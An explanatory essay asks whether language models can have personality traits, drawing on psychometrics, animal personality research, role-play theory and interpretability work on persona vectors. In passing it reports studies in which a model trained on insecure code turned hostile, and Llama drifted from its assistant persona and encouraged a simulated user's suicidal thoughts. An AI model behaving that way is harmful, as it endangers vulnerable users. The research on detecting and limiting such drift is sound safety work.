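This reply is right that conduct is the evidence in both cases. But the same conduct can be strong evidence about one author and weak evidence about another. Suppose 60% of caring people would send a long, thoughtful message to a stranger with bad news, and only 10% of uncaring people would. An observer who initially puts the probability that a person is caring at 50% should raise it to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%, after seeing such a message. The message is informative because it takes time and effort that an uncaring person would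 rather spend on something else.

A model writes the message in seconds. Its developers have trained it to answer helpfully, and in the experiment a researcher has told it to be empathetic, so it would write much the same message whether or not it had any wider tendency to care. Both percentages in the example then become nearly 100%, so the observer should stay at 50%.

The crisis responders also wrote on request, so their replies are not good evidence that they care either. Better evidence is that they volunteer to take calls from strangers in distress. A fair test of a model would likewise look at what it does when nobody has asked for compassion. For example, the test could record whether the model notices that a user who wants help with a spreadsheet is close to tears, and whether it still notices when told to finish quickly. If the model did this consistently across many situations,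 the case for calling it caring would be much better, at least as a description of its behavior.

Telling readers that the author is an AI can change their ratings. In the first experiment with crisis responders, GPT-4 led by 0.83 points when readers did not know who had written the replies and by 0.38 when they did. The label can't change how well a reply is written, so it must have changed what readers assumed about the author or how they felt about AI. Ovsyannikova and colleagues consider both a general dislike of machine-made content and a legitimate doubt that an AI can care as explanations. If the doubt explains the smaller lead, readers were already separating skill from disposition, and the remaining 0.38 points may be closer to a measure of writing skill alone. However, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found no such penalty for replies that people believed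 an AI had written.

Schlegel and colleagues give another reason to infer typical conduct from ability. They argue that people fall short of their best when they are tired, busy or in a bad mood, whereas an AI can perform at its maximum in every interaction. If so, a model's test score would also indicate how it usually behaves. The models' scores varied little over ten attempts, but those attempts used the same questions and instructions.

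It seems a model can do well on questions about emotions and still respond poorly to someone in conversation. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a set of emotional test questions and also compared their replies in emotional dialogues. GPT-5 had the second-highest average on the questions in both Chinese and English, but in the dialogues it came last in Chinese and eighth in English. When a user described an anniversary dinner for which her husband had arrived late and without a gift, GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options. Kimi K2, which had scored lower than GPT-5 on the questions, came first in the English dialogues.

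Researchers can also study tendencies directly, by recording how a model responds when there is no correct answer and comparing its responses with people's. In a 2024 paper, *A Turing Test of Whether AI Chatbots Are Behaviorally Similar to Humans*, Qiaozhu Mei and three colleagues compared a chatbot's answers to a personality questionnaire, and its choices in economic games, with the distributions of human responses. In these games, players decide, for instance, how much money to share with a stranger.

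*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* includes a newer questionnaire comparison. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5 averaged 4.27 for agreeableness, compared with a human mean of 3.66 (standard deviation 0.72), and 4.69 for conscientiousness, compared with a human mean of 3.55 (standard deviation 0.73). If the human scores roughly follow a bell curve, about one person in five rates themselves as more agreeable than GPT-5 rates itself, and about one in seventeen as more conscientious. GPT-5 averaged 3.10 for extraversion, slightly below the human mean of 3.18.

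## What a trait dimension describes, and whether it can describe a machine

GPT-5's questionnaire score for agreeableness places it on a scale that psychologists built by comparing people with one another. Anything that can fill in the questionnaire can be scored, but the score isn't necessarily meaningful. A bronze statue 1.8 meters tall that weighs 400 kg has a body mass index of 400 / 1.8², or about 123. In a person that would indicate extreme obesity, but the statue contains no fat. The index is informative about people because fat is a common reason one person is heavier than another of the same height. Similarly, whether GPT-5's score is informative depends on what agreeableness describes in people and whether a language model has anything of the kind.

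### Differences between people and differences within a person

Psychologists found the Big Five in correlations across many people, so the five dimensions describe how a population varies. This doesn't imply that each person contains five corresponding parts.

Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, illustrate the gap with typing. Someone forced to type faster makes more mistakes, yet fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones. The table shows how both can be true, using invented numbers for three typists, with errors given per 1,000 words.

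| Typist | Slow pace | Usual pace | Fast pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 30 words a minute, 16 errors | 40 words a minute, 18 errors | 50 words a minute, 20 errors |
| Office worker | 50 words a minute, 10 errors | 60 words a minute, 12 errors | 70 words a minute, 14 errors |
| Professional | 70 words a minute, 4 errors | 80 words a minute, 6 errors | 90 words a minute, 8 errors |

Each typist makes 2 more errors for every extra 10 words a minute, so speed and errors correlate perfectly within a person (+1). But at their usual speeds, each typist is 20 words a minute faster than the one above and makes 6 fewer errors, so the correlation across people is −1. A researcher who saw only the middle column might wrongly advise the beginner to type faster to make fewer errors.

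The same can happen with the structure of personality. Talkative people tend to be lively, but one woman may talk most when she is nervous and be liveliest when she is working alone. According to *Idiographic Traits*, people have unique personality structures that are sensitive to their situations, and these structures stay consistent over time in some people but not in others.

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar set out the conditions under which findings about a population also apply to its individual members. As Borsboom and Haslbeck explain, each person's behavior must be stationary, which rules out trends over time, and the same process must generate everyone's behavior. People would then be largely interchangeable, like the particles in a gas. According to *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology*, few psychological processes meet such conditions.

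People's behavior also varies a lot from moment to moment. In *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, more than 900 people repeatedly rated their current state over six days. Differences between people accounted for 16% of the variance for extraversion, and 26% for agreeableness and neuroticism. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites a similar range of 18% to 33% for the Big Five. The rest of the variance comes from changes within each person and any error in the ratings.

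A trait therefore shows up mainly in averages. If ρ is the share of variance between people and a person's n ratings are otherwise independent, then the reliability of their average, meaning the share of its variance that reflects lasting differences, is

reliability = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Watching one conversation is a poor way to judge how extraverted somebody is. If one rating has a reliability of ρ = 0.16, the average of 20 ratings has a reliability of 0.79.

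Even a reliable average need not correspond to something inside the person. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) discusses a 2003 argument by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden that differences in a trait may cause differences in test scores between people, even though the trait has no causal role within any one person. Their example is Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He looks at the numbers, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. This takes perception and memory, but his intelligence isn't a further step in the process. "Intelligence" describes how his results compare with other people's. Ben's punctuality looks similar. He sets an alarm, remembers the meeting and leaves early, and his conscientiousness isn't an additional step.

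The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that if a trait is a cause at all, it must act within the individual. Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind these statistical models are. Differences between people can also be evidence about what happens inside them. Borsboom and Haslbeck note that researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing people, not by following one smoker over time. But such an inference needs a theory of the process inside the individual, and factor analysis doesn't supply one.

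### Which population an AI system belongs to

If a trait is a dimension along which things differ, anyone who assigns one to an AI system has to specify which differences it summarizes. The system could be compared with humans, other AI models, or repeated runs of itself.

Most people who call a system "more agreeable than any human" have the first comparison in mind. But adding one system to a sample of 10,000 people barely changes the correlations, so the factors remain human factors whatever the system is like. The system is therefore scored on dimensions derived from differences among people. The comparison also assumes measurement invariance, which is a separate problem.

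AI models are closer to the populations psychologists study, because their manners can differ in lasting ways. But many models share an underlying network or learned from much of the same text, so they are not independent in the way unrelated people are. A company can also change the population at will. If it released 500 versions of one model that differed only in cheerfulness, a factor analysis of all models would produce a large cheerfulness factor.

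Post-training creates a further difficulty by making assistants alike. In the earlier factor analysis example, "talkative" and "outgoing" had loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, which gave them a correlation of 0.56 among people. Suppose the loadings are the same among assistants, but extraversion has only a tenth of the variance, and the part of each rating not due to extraversion varies as much as before. The covariance of the two ratings falls to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.056. Their variances fall from 1 to 0.424 and 0.559, so the correlation is 0.056 / √(0.424 × 0.559), or about 0.12. A researcher might well find no extraversion factor, even if every assistant talked more than any human. Failing to find a factor among models would therefore not show that they lack the corresponding behavior.

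Repeated runs of one model are statistically the tidiest population. A model's answers usually vary because the software picks each next piece of text partly at random. If engineers leave the network alone and start every run with the same instructions, the same process generates each run and nothing drifts between them. This is close to what Molenaar requires, so statistics from many runs do apply to any single one. (Within one long conversation the requirement can fail, because earlier messages influence later ones.)

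But interchangeable runs have no lasting differences for a trait to describe. One run being chattier than the next is like Ana being chattier on Tuesday than on Monday. Repeated runs help estimate a model's average behavior accurately, but calling that average high or low still requires a comparison with other models or with people.

### Four accounts of what a trait is

Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about what it means to have a trait, and some of their accounts apply to machines more easily than others.

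*The Act Frequency Approach to Personality* (Buss and Craik, 1983) gives the least demanding account of a trait. On this account, "Mary is arrogant" means that over some period Mary did arrogant things often, relative to a norm. The word summarizes what she did without explaining it. Buss and Craik compare this to calling a glass "brittle", which describes its tendency to shatter, while its molecular structure explains why it shatters. Similarly, "dominant" describes somebody who takes charge after an accident, but the explanation might lie in genes or social roles.

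To find out which acts count as examples of a trait, they asked students to think of, say, the most dominant people they knew and write down things those people had done. This produced 100 acts for each of six traits, and judges rated how good an example each act was. Forbidding someone to leave the room was among the best examples of dominance, and walking ahead of everybody else was among the worst. The judges agreed least about agreeable acts, with an average agreement between judges of 0.12, compared with 0.44 for quarrelsome acts, so people may find it easier to recognize quarrelsome behavior than to say what being agreeable consists of.

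A language model could be agreeable in this sense. A researcher would list agreeable acts, record a large sample of conversations and count how often the acts occur. The lists written for people would need replacing because they include acts a language model can't perform. One of the best examples of agreeableness, for instance, was readily doing the dishes after dinner. The researcher would also have to count acts per opportunity, because a model that talks with millions of people will send more kind messages than any person ever has, and a higher total isn't what people mean by being kinder.

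It may also be hard to say which trait an act belongs to. Angleitner and Demtröder (1988), in *Acts and dispositions*, repeated the study in German and found that many acts were highly typical of more than one trait. Buss and Craik's list for submissiveness includes continuing to apologize for a minor mistake, which chatbots often do, but a reader could just as easily attribute this to agreeableness. *Culture and the Behavioral Manifestations of Traits* gives the method some support. Combined counts of acts in two cultures had a structure resembling the Big Five, although many acts again belonged to several traits.

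Others think a trait is an inner cause of behavior. Allport saw traits as real structures in the nervous system, and McCrae and Costa treat the Big Five as basic tendencies with a biological origin. Taken literally, these views exclude software. A looser version would require only a lasting feature of the system that produces, for example, agreeable behavior in many situations.

GPT-5's questionnaire score doesn't show that it has such a feature, just as Einstein's test result doesn't reveal a step called intelligence. Psychologists can't slightly lower a person's intelligence and repeat the test, but engineers can alter part of a network, repeat the question and compare the answers. If one internal change made a model ruder to customers, less generous in economic games and quicker to find fault, all with the same instructions, that would be better evidence for an inner cause than psychologists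 usually have about people.

DeYoung (2014) describes traits in terms of cybernetics, the study of goal-directed systems that regulate themselves through feedback. Such a system compares its current situation with a goal, acts to reduce the difference and checks again, as a thermostat does with temperature. *Integrating Cybernetic Big Five Theory with the free energy principle* states that human beings are systems of this kind. In DeYoung's theory, traits reflect variation in the parameters, or settings, of mechanisms that evolved for this kind of control. He distinguishes them from "characteristic adaptations", which are the goals, interpretations and strategies specific to a person's circumstances. Wanting to finish a nursing degree would be a characteristic adaptation. How easily distractions pull somebody away from any long-term goal would be closer to a trait.

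A chatbot that answers one question and stops barely fits this description. An AI agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again fits it much better. One of its settings might be how many times it can fail before it gives up. If the same setting governed its persistence at programming, research and booking flights, it would resemble a trait. A customer's instruction to keep trying until the program works would be more like a characteristic adaptation. DeYoung's definition refers to evolved mechanisms, and natural selection did not produce AI agents, but it is not obvious why a setting's origin should matter if it has the same function.

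This account also gives a fairly clear meaning to "outside the human range". If the most stubborn person alive gave up after 1,000 attempts and an agent continued for 100,000, the agent's setting would be more extreme than any person's. The agent might still not be extremely conscientious, since that depends on what else the setting affected. An agent that kept retrying a hopeless plan but never checked its own work would be persistent but not conscientious.

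Philosophers who treat traits as dispositions often include feelings as well as behavior. Buss and Craik cite Stuart Hampshire, who held in 1953 that words such as "generous" summarize the trend of a person's behavior, thoughts and feelings. Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a related account of belief, in which believing something means having a certain profile of dispositions to act, think and have conscious experiences. A similar profile for kindness might include helping people, noticing when they need help and feeling glad when things go well for them.

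A disposition also concerns what would happen. A glass can be brittle without ever breaking, whereas Buss and Craik require actual incidents. A model could therefore be disposed to help people before anyone had used it, although it would not yet have an act frequency. If it had no feelings, it would still match only part of the profile for kindness, but whether it is kind need not have a yes-or-no answer. A man who gives a lot to charity and resents every payment is generous in his conduct but not in his feelings, and a model might likewise be kind only in its conduct.

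### Conduct and feeling in the five traits

The missing feelings matter more for some traits than for others. The table sorts some of the content of the Big Five into conduct and inner life. Its wording comes mostly from the short questionnaire in *Personality Traits and Further Training* and the descriptions in *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts*. The sorting takes some judgment, since a word like "warm" can describe either conduct or inner life.

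| Trait | Mostly conduct | Mostly inner life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientiousness | Does a thorough job, is orderly | Feels bound by duty |
| Extraversion | Is talkative, is assertive | Feels energetic, enjoys company |
| Agreeableness | Is considerate, rarely finds fault with others | Trusts people, feels sympathy |
| Openness | Produces imaginative ideas, seeks variety | Is curious, enjoys art |
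| Neuroticism | Acts impulsively, snaps at people | Gets nervous easily, feels depressed |

Conscientiousness is the easiest trait to apply to machines, because a tester can check whether a system finished a task, followed the instructions and caught its own errors without knowing whether the system feels anything. But self-discipline, which is part of conscientiousness, may not carry over. In people it usually means doing a job despite wanting to do something else, and software with no competing wish can be reliable without being self-disciplined.

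Extraversion and agreeableness only partly apply to chatbots. A model can be talkative and make unrequested suggestions, but ordinary chatbots wait for a user to write first, so they can't show the part of extraversion that involves approaching strangers. For agreeableness, it is easy to observe whether replies are considerate. Altruism is harder to assess because it normally involves giving up something one values, and it is unclear what a chatbot gives up when it helps somebody for another hour.

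For openness, judges can rate how original a system's stories are, but those ratings may measure an ability more than a trait. Curiosity would have to show in what the system explores when it has a choice. An agent that repeatedly spent spare time on unfamiliar subjects would behave like a curious person. Being moved by a piece of music, however, is an experience, and a fluent review doesn't establish that the reviewer had it.

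Neuroticism applies least well to machines because it is mostly a tendency to have unpleasant feelings. Somebody who often worries but hides it well is still neurotic. If a system feels nothing, it is neither neurotic nor calm. A purely behavioral version could measure, for example, how much a system's work deteriorates after an insult or a threat. That trait would be worth measuring, but "stability under pressure" would be a better name for it.

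Research on how people perceive minds makes a similar division. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe two dimensions along which people attribute mental capacities, agency (which includes planning, self-control and communication) and experience (which includes pain, pleasure and hunger). Conscientiousness falls mainly under agency and neuroticism under experience. Freire and colleagues stress that attributing competence or agency to a system does not imply that it has experiences. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, for the impression of a mind that human-like language creates, as when a chatbot writes "I'm worried about your deadline".

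One response is to apply only the behavioral half of each trait to machines. This would be reasonable, but the result may not deserve the old name. Psychologists group talking a lot and enjoying company under extraversion because the two go together across people, but they need not go together in a language model. Someone who hears that a colleague is extraverted can guess that she talks a lot and probably likes parties, but hearing that a chatbot is extraverted gives no similar reason to think it enjoys company.

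### Animal personality as a precedent

Researchers have applied human trait words to other species with some success. In 1999, Samuel Gosling and Oliver John reviewed 19 studies of personality factors in 12 nonhuman species. Factors resembling extraversion, neuroticism and agreeableness appeared most widely, followed by openness. Only chimpanzees had a separate conscientiousness factor. Neuroticism is easier to apply to animals because they can clearly be fearful, while conscientiousness is harder because they rarely have tasks to finish. The order is almost reversed for language models, where conscientiousness is the easiest trait to apply and neuroticism the hardest.

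The resemblances depend partly on the reviewers' interpretation. Gosling and John sorted the animal factors into the human Big Five, plus dominance and activity. They counted boldness in octopuses as a form of extraversion, comparing a shy octopus, which stays in its den at feeding time or releases ink, to a person who stays at home on a Saturday night. Somebody who began with a list of octopus traits might not have grouped the two together.

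*From mice to men* (Gosling, 2001) found that personality ratings of animals are generally reliable and show some validity. Across 21 rating studies, different observers' ratings correlated at 0.52 on average, about as high as when people rate other people. Agreement alone doesn't rule out projection, though, because observers from the same culture may share a mistaken idea of what a cheetah is like.

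Better evidence against pure projection comes from hyenas. *Personality Dimensions in Spotted Hyenas (Crocuta crocuta)* (Gosling, 1998) reports ratings of 34 hyenas by four people who knew them well. Five broad dimensions captured about 75% of the variance: assertiveness, excitability, agreeableness towards humans, sociability and curiosity. These are not the five found in humans. Females were more assertive than males, as Gosling had expected for this species. If the raters had simply imposed their picture of human personality, a conscientiousness factor would probably have appeared, and sociability and assertiveness might have merged into extraversion, as they do in people.

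Researchers could apply the same procedure to AI by asking people who know many models well to rate them on a long list of words, then seeing which factors appear. The list should include words that matter for models but not for people, because a factor can't emerge if nobody rated anything related to it. Even then, projection would be harder to rule out than with hyenas because language models, unlike hyenas, learned from human writing. A human-looking pattern in their behavior could come from the characters in that writing, even if raters described the behavior perfectly.

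The precedent is also not enough to support the claim of a superhuman trait. According to Gosling's 2001 review, most animal studies examine variation within one species, and the lack of standard descriptors makes it hard to summarize findings across species. A hyena that scores high on assertiveness is assertive compared with other hyenas, but its score gives no basis for calling it more assertive than a particular human. A factor analysis of AI models would likewise give no basis for comparing them with humans.

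The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo wants to measure humans, animals and machines in one framework. In a 2017 post for Cambridge University Press about his book *The Measure of All Minds*, he calls evaluating and comparing their abilities and personality traits an urgent research area. He treats intelligence as a collection of behavioral features and rejects a single gold standard for it. His wider proposal, universal psychometrics, starts from the problem that machines have no natural population. People can build any machine they like, so a percentile among machines depends on which ones happen to exist. He therefore wants to define measures by the tasks themselves, including their difficulty, instead of by how a subject ranks among others.

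Comparing subjects by the difficulty of the tasks they can complete is promising for abilities. A tester can lengthen a maze or make a calculation more complex, and see how far a child, a crow and a program each get. Traits need a different kind of scale, and one candidate is how strong a temptation or distraction a subject can withstand. To measure honesty, a tester could offer larger and larger bribes for a lie. But £1,000 tempts most people, while a crow has no use for it and a language model may not want anything it could buy. To compare their honesty, the tester needs temptations of equal strength for all three, which requires knowing what each of them wants.

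## Which part of an AI system could have a personality

If a crow is bold, the trait belongs to the whole animal. It is harder to say what a language model's traits belong to, because the same software can sound like a different character in each of its many conversations.

### Five candidates

Suppose a hotel chain builds a booking service on a language model, and observers rate the extraversion of its replies from 1 to 5. The scores in the table are invented.

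| Candidate | In the example | Extraversion | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained network | The software that the hotel rents from a developer | No single score | Until the developer retires it |
| Assistant persona | The model's manner when it has no instructions | 3.4 | As long as the network |
| Deployed product | The model with the hotel's instructions to be bubbly and its notes on returning guests | 4.5 | Until the hotel edits the instructions |
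| Single conversation | Replies to a guest who is traveling to a funeral | 2.5 | Ten minutes |
| Role played on request | A shy owl in a bedtime story for a guest's son | 1.3 | One story |

The same network can produce characters with different personalities. An AI product may be extraverted, for example, while an owl character it plays is not. The network therefore has no single extraversion score, and averaging the characters' scores wouldn't help, because the average would depend on which roles people happened to request. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, used language models to simulate societies of a hundred agents, each with its own level of every Big Five trait.

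### Role-play and the thing that answers

The influential paper *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot is always playing a role, even when it seems to be itself. The network continues a text plausibly. A chatbot's text usually opens with a description of a helpful assistant, so the network writes what such an assistant would write. If the conversation turns into a love triangle, it may write what a rejected lover would.

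Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's role-play with the game of 20 questions. A human player picks an object at the start, but a chatbot typically picks nothing and just makes each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. They think characters work in the same way. At any point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and each reply narrows them down. They conclude that it is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice behind the characters.

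If so, only the network's characters can be agreeable or disagreeable, not the network itself. But Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about networks before post-training. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a newer view, on which post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the rest. A company's instructions can also set a product's character in advance. This is much like an example from Shanahan and colleagues, in which a chatbot playing 20 questions could commit to an object by recording it in hidden notes.

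In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that the thing on the other end of a conversation is a "quasi-agent", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Beckmann and Butlin explain that he rejects the network because it is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. He also rejects the hardware, because successive messages may go to computers in New York, Texas and California. He settles on the thread, a series of runs that carry on one conversation in turn, even if the company switches models partway through.

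Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, replies that almost nothing except the transcript persists from one step to the next, so the lasting partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the network also carries internal information forward. When researchers asked the model Claude for a line that rhymed with "grab it", a signal for "rabbit" appeared inside the network before Claude began the line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

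Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the partner differently, by locating the character in the exchange between user and model. They argue that the character plausibly has a mind if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts the conversation better than simpler descriptions do. A ruthless queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons fails this test because the two players' minds already explain the game. They argue that a chatbot's character could pass because neither the user's imagination nor a mind inside the model explains the conversation as simply.

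Saying that a system has a personality requires fewer assumptions than saying it has a mind. "This product is agreeable" could be a useful prediction even if Birch is right. But a personality has to belong to something that lasts. Chalmers's thread is a reasonable answer to what is replying now, but many threads end within minutes, and the quiet replies to the grieving guest are more like a mood than a trait. The assistant persona and the product are better candidates because they recur across many conversations. Beckmann and Butlin also treat personas as serious candidates, and define them as stable profiles of dispositions that an observer can identify again.

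### How consistent a trait has to be

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that people behave much less consistently across situations than the idea of a trait suggests. For example, someone who never cheats on her taxes may lie to her friends. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* describes evidence that consistency across situations is "low or moderate at best", so hardly anyone would have a trait if having one meant behaving the same way everywhere.

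William Fleeson replied that a trait is a distribution of varying states. Someone may be silent on Monday and the center of attention on Friday, but how outgoing she is on average, and how much that varies, will be close to the same from one fortnight to the next. *How Stable, Really?* summarizes the studies in which Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher tested this idea. The typical person regularly showed most levels of most states, but people's scores on ordinary questionnaires still predicted their overall levels.

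People's average levels of a trait are very stable. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, people's average extraversion in one week, based on reports of their experiences, correlated at 0.95 with their average in the next. The spread of their reports correlated at 0.82, so how much a person varies also seems to be fairly stable.

By this standard, a model can have a trait even if its behavior varies between conversations, as long as the average and spread of that behavior are similar whenever it meets a similar mix of situations. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that models' questionnaire scores were stable under neutral conditions but shifted with the location researchers described. In domestic or service settings, GPT-4o-mini often scored slightly lower on conscientiousness and higher on neuroticism. People also behave differently at home and at work, so some variation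 is to be expected. A change in scores would be more worrying if it came from something unrelated to the trait, such as the order of the questions.

### How far questionnaire scores shift

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues looked for such changes in 25 openly available models, collecting more than 2 million responses. They used a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item one for "dark" traits such as narcissism. They put the questions in 250 orders and reworded each one 100 times. In most experiments, they also turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words.

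Just reordering the questions changed the models' answers. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a 5-point scale. For comparison, a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 once has a standard deviation of 0.3.

The order of the questions mattered only when earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, which suggests that a model's previous answers influence its next one. Keeping this history made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. For those four, rewording the questions caused more variation than reordering alone. Asking models to reason before they answered also usually increased the variation. Replacing items that suit machines poorly, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue"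 to "Focuses on negative aspects", did not help.

The data from Tosato and colleagues don't support their suggestion that current models may lack the foundations for genuinely consistent behavior. The standard deviation of 0.3 is for single questions, and a Big Five score averages about nine of them. If the answers vary independently, the standard deviation of the score is 0.3 / √9, or 0.1. It stays at 0.3 only if all nine answers rise and fall together. People's agreeableness scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so shifts of 0.1 to 0.3 would rarely turn a very agreeable model into a disagreeable one.

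The study also has no human comparison, because no people filled in 250 shuffled versions. It measured how models describe themselves, which may differ from how they behave.

There is also reason to be skeptical of the larger models' better consistency. Their scores were more extreme, even falling outside the range typical of people, and answers at the top of the scale can't vary upwards. Tosato and colleagues note that this ceiling effect may have reduced the variation.

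*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also found that models' scores were volatile and proposed that a model's personality is a changing distribution rather than a fixed set of traits. The paper presents this as a difference from people, but Fleeson describes people's traits as distributions too, so the more important question is whether the distribution itself is stable.

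### Traits as directions inside a network

Researchers can also look for a trait inside the network. As the network processes text, each layer represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues published a method for finding a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. They called this pattern a persona vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language.

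To find a vector for rudeness, researchers prompt a model to answer questions rudely and then to answer them without any rudeness. They average the activations for each set of answers and subtract:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

This invented example uses three numbers, though a real layer has thousands. If the rude answers average (2, 5, 1) and the polite ones average (2, 1, 4), the vector is the difference, (0, 4, −3). Its first number is 0 because that average is the same for rude and polite answers. To measure how rude a new reply is, a researcher multiplies its activations by the matching numbers in the vector, adds the results and divides by the vector's length, 5. The polite average scores (4 × 1 − 3 × 4) / 5 = −1.6, and the rude average scores (4 × 5 − 3 × 1) / 5 = 3.4.

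The vector can also change the model's behavior. While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of the vector to its activations:

new activation = old activation + α × persona vector

With α = 1, the polite average becomes the rude average. A negative α pushes the model towards politeness. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), as well as for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humor. Pushing the model along a vector changed how strongly it showed the trait. Later researchers extracted two vectors for each Big Five trait, one for the high end and one for the low end.

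One internal change can alter a model's replies on many unrelated subjects, which is some evidence that traits are inner causes of behaviour. The same can happen by accident in training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express hostile views in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Beckmann and Butlin explain this as a shift along an "evil" direction that the network already had. However, the directions for different traits are not independent and move together during training, so pushing a model towards one trait may also bring out others.

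Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant persona in the same way. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which was among the most capable models at the time. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answered 240 questions in each role under five versions of the role's instructions. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to find the directions along which the roles differed most. The population in this analysis was therefore the set of characters one network can play.

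In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was near the reviewers and consultants. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across the roles. Pushing models towards the assistant end of this axis made them less likely to give harmful answers when a user told them to play a character who would give them.

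The models stayed near the assistant end when simulated users asked for help with code, but drifted away when users described emotional troubles or pressed the models about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. To prevent this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis. The software adjusted the activations only when they fell below this minimum, raising them back to it. This reduced harmful answers to the role-play requests by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

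The results strengthen the case that the assistant persona could have traits. The persona corresponds to an identifiable region inside the network, although an ordinary conversation can move the model out of that region.

### Pushing a trait past the human range

Unlike questionnaires, steering seems to provide a scale with no upper limit. If a steering strength of α = 1 makes a model as rude as it is when playing a rude person, then α = 10 might seem to make it ruder than anyone.

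When Lu and colleagues pushed models away from the assistant persona, pushing harder produced a different character rather than more of one trait. Qwen, told to act as a debugger, normally gave its name as Qwen. After a moderate push, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. After a stronger push, it called itself C-17 and wrote about praying to the god of the code. At the extreme, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose. A strong enough push also made the output worse.

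The assistant axis is not a single trait, so a vector for rudeness might work over a wider range, but it would probably still fail at some point. In the invented example, α = 10 changes the polite average from (2, 1, 4) to (2, 41, −26). Later layers may never have received numbers like these in training, so the model could produce garbled text instead of ruder text.

People also have no position on this scale. A researcher could run somebody's emails through the network and compute how far they lie along the rudeness direction, but that would measure how strongly one particular network represents the text as rude. A push of α = 10 is ten times as large as a push of α = 1, but that doesn't make the system ruder than every human. Steering might still produce a system whose behavior is more extreme than anyone's. To show that, a researcher would have to compare its replies with people's on a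 scale that applies to both.

### Consistency beyond any person

A more promising idea is that a superhuman personality would vary less than any person's. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire. The score was identical in all 50 runs for 30% of the combinations of question and condition.

But those runs all began in the same way, which is closer to replaying Ana's Monday 50 times than to watching her for 50 days. Models are less consistent as a conversation continues. In the same study, four out of five models reported worse symptoms as a neutral conversation went on. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models' descriptions of themselves hardly changed between the 6th and 18th turns, but observers found that the most pronounced personas faded. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) reports that characters played by models kept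 their values less consistently across topics than people do, even though the comparison favored the models. Those models were much older, so newer ones may do better.

A rough calculation also suggests that models are not yet unusually steady. An older adult's average extraversion has a correlation of 0.95 between weeks, so it typically changes by √(2 × (1 − 0.95)), or about 0.3 of the standard deviation between people. In the study by Tosato and colleagues, a large model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 points, so two runs typically differ by 0.14 to 0.42 points, or 0.2 to 0.6 of the standard deviation between people in agreeableness. The comparison mixes different traits and questionnaires, but changing the question order seems to have shifted the model's scores about as much as an older adult's average shifts from one week to the next.

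Engineers could probably improve on this, for example by limiting activations as Lu and colleagues did. A system steadier than any person therefore seems feasible, but steadiness alone is not much of an achievement, since an ordinary email program already has it. It would also be unpleasant in a hotel service that was just as bubbly with a guest on her way to a funeral as with a couple on their honeymoon.

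A better standard is to stay the same when the situation gives no reason to change, and to adapt when it does. A tester could give a system the same complaint as its first call of the day and as its thousandth, in different wordings and after different callers. The tester could then compare how much the system's patience varied with how much it varied in the steadiest people available. The test should also include callers who need different treatment, so that a system couldn't do well by ignoring what callers tell it. A system that outperformed everyone on both parts could reasonably be called superhumanly consistent. It might still have only average patience, since the test measures how reliably a system shows a trait, not how much of it the system has.

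## What human personality questionnaires measure in language models

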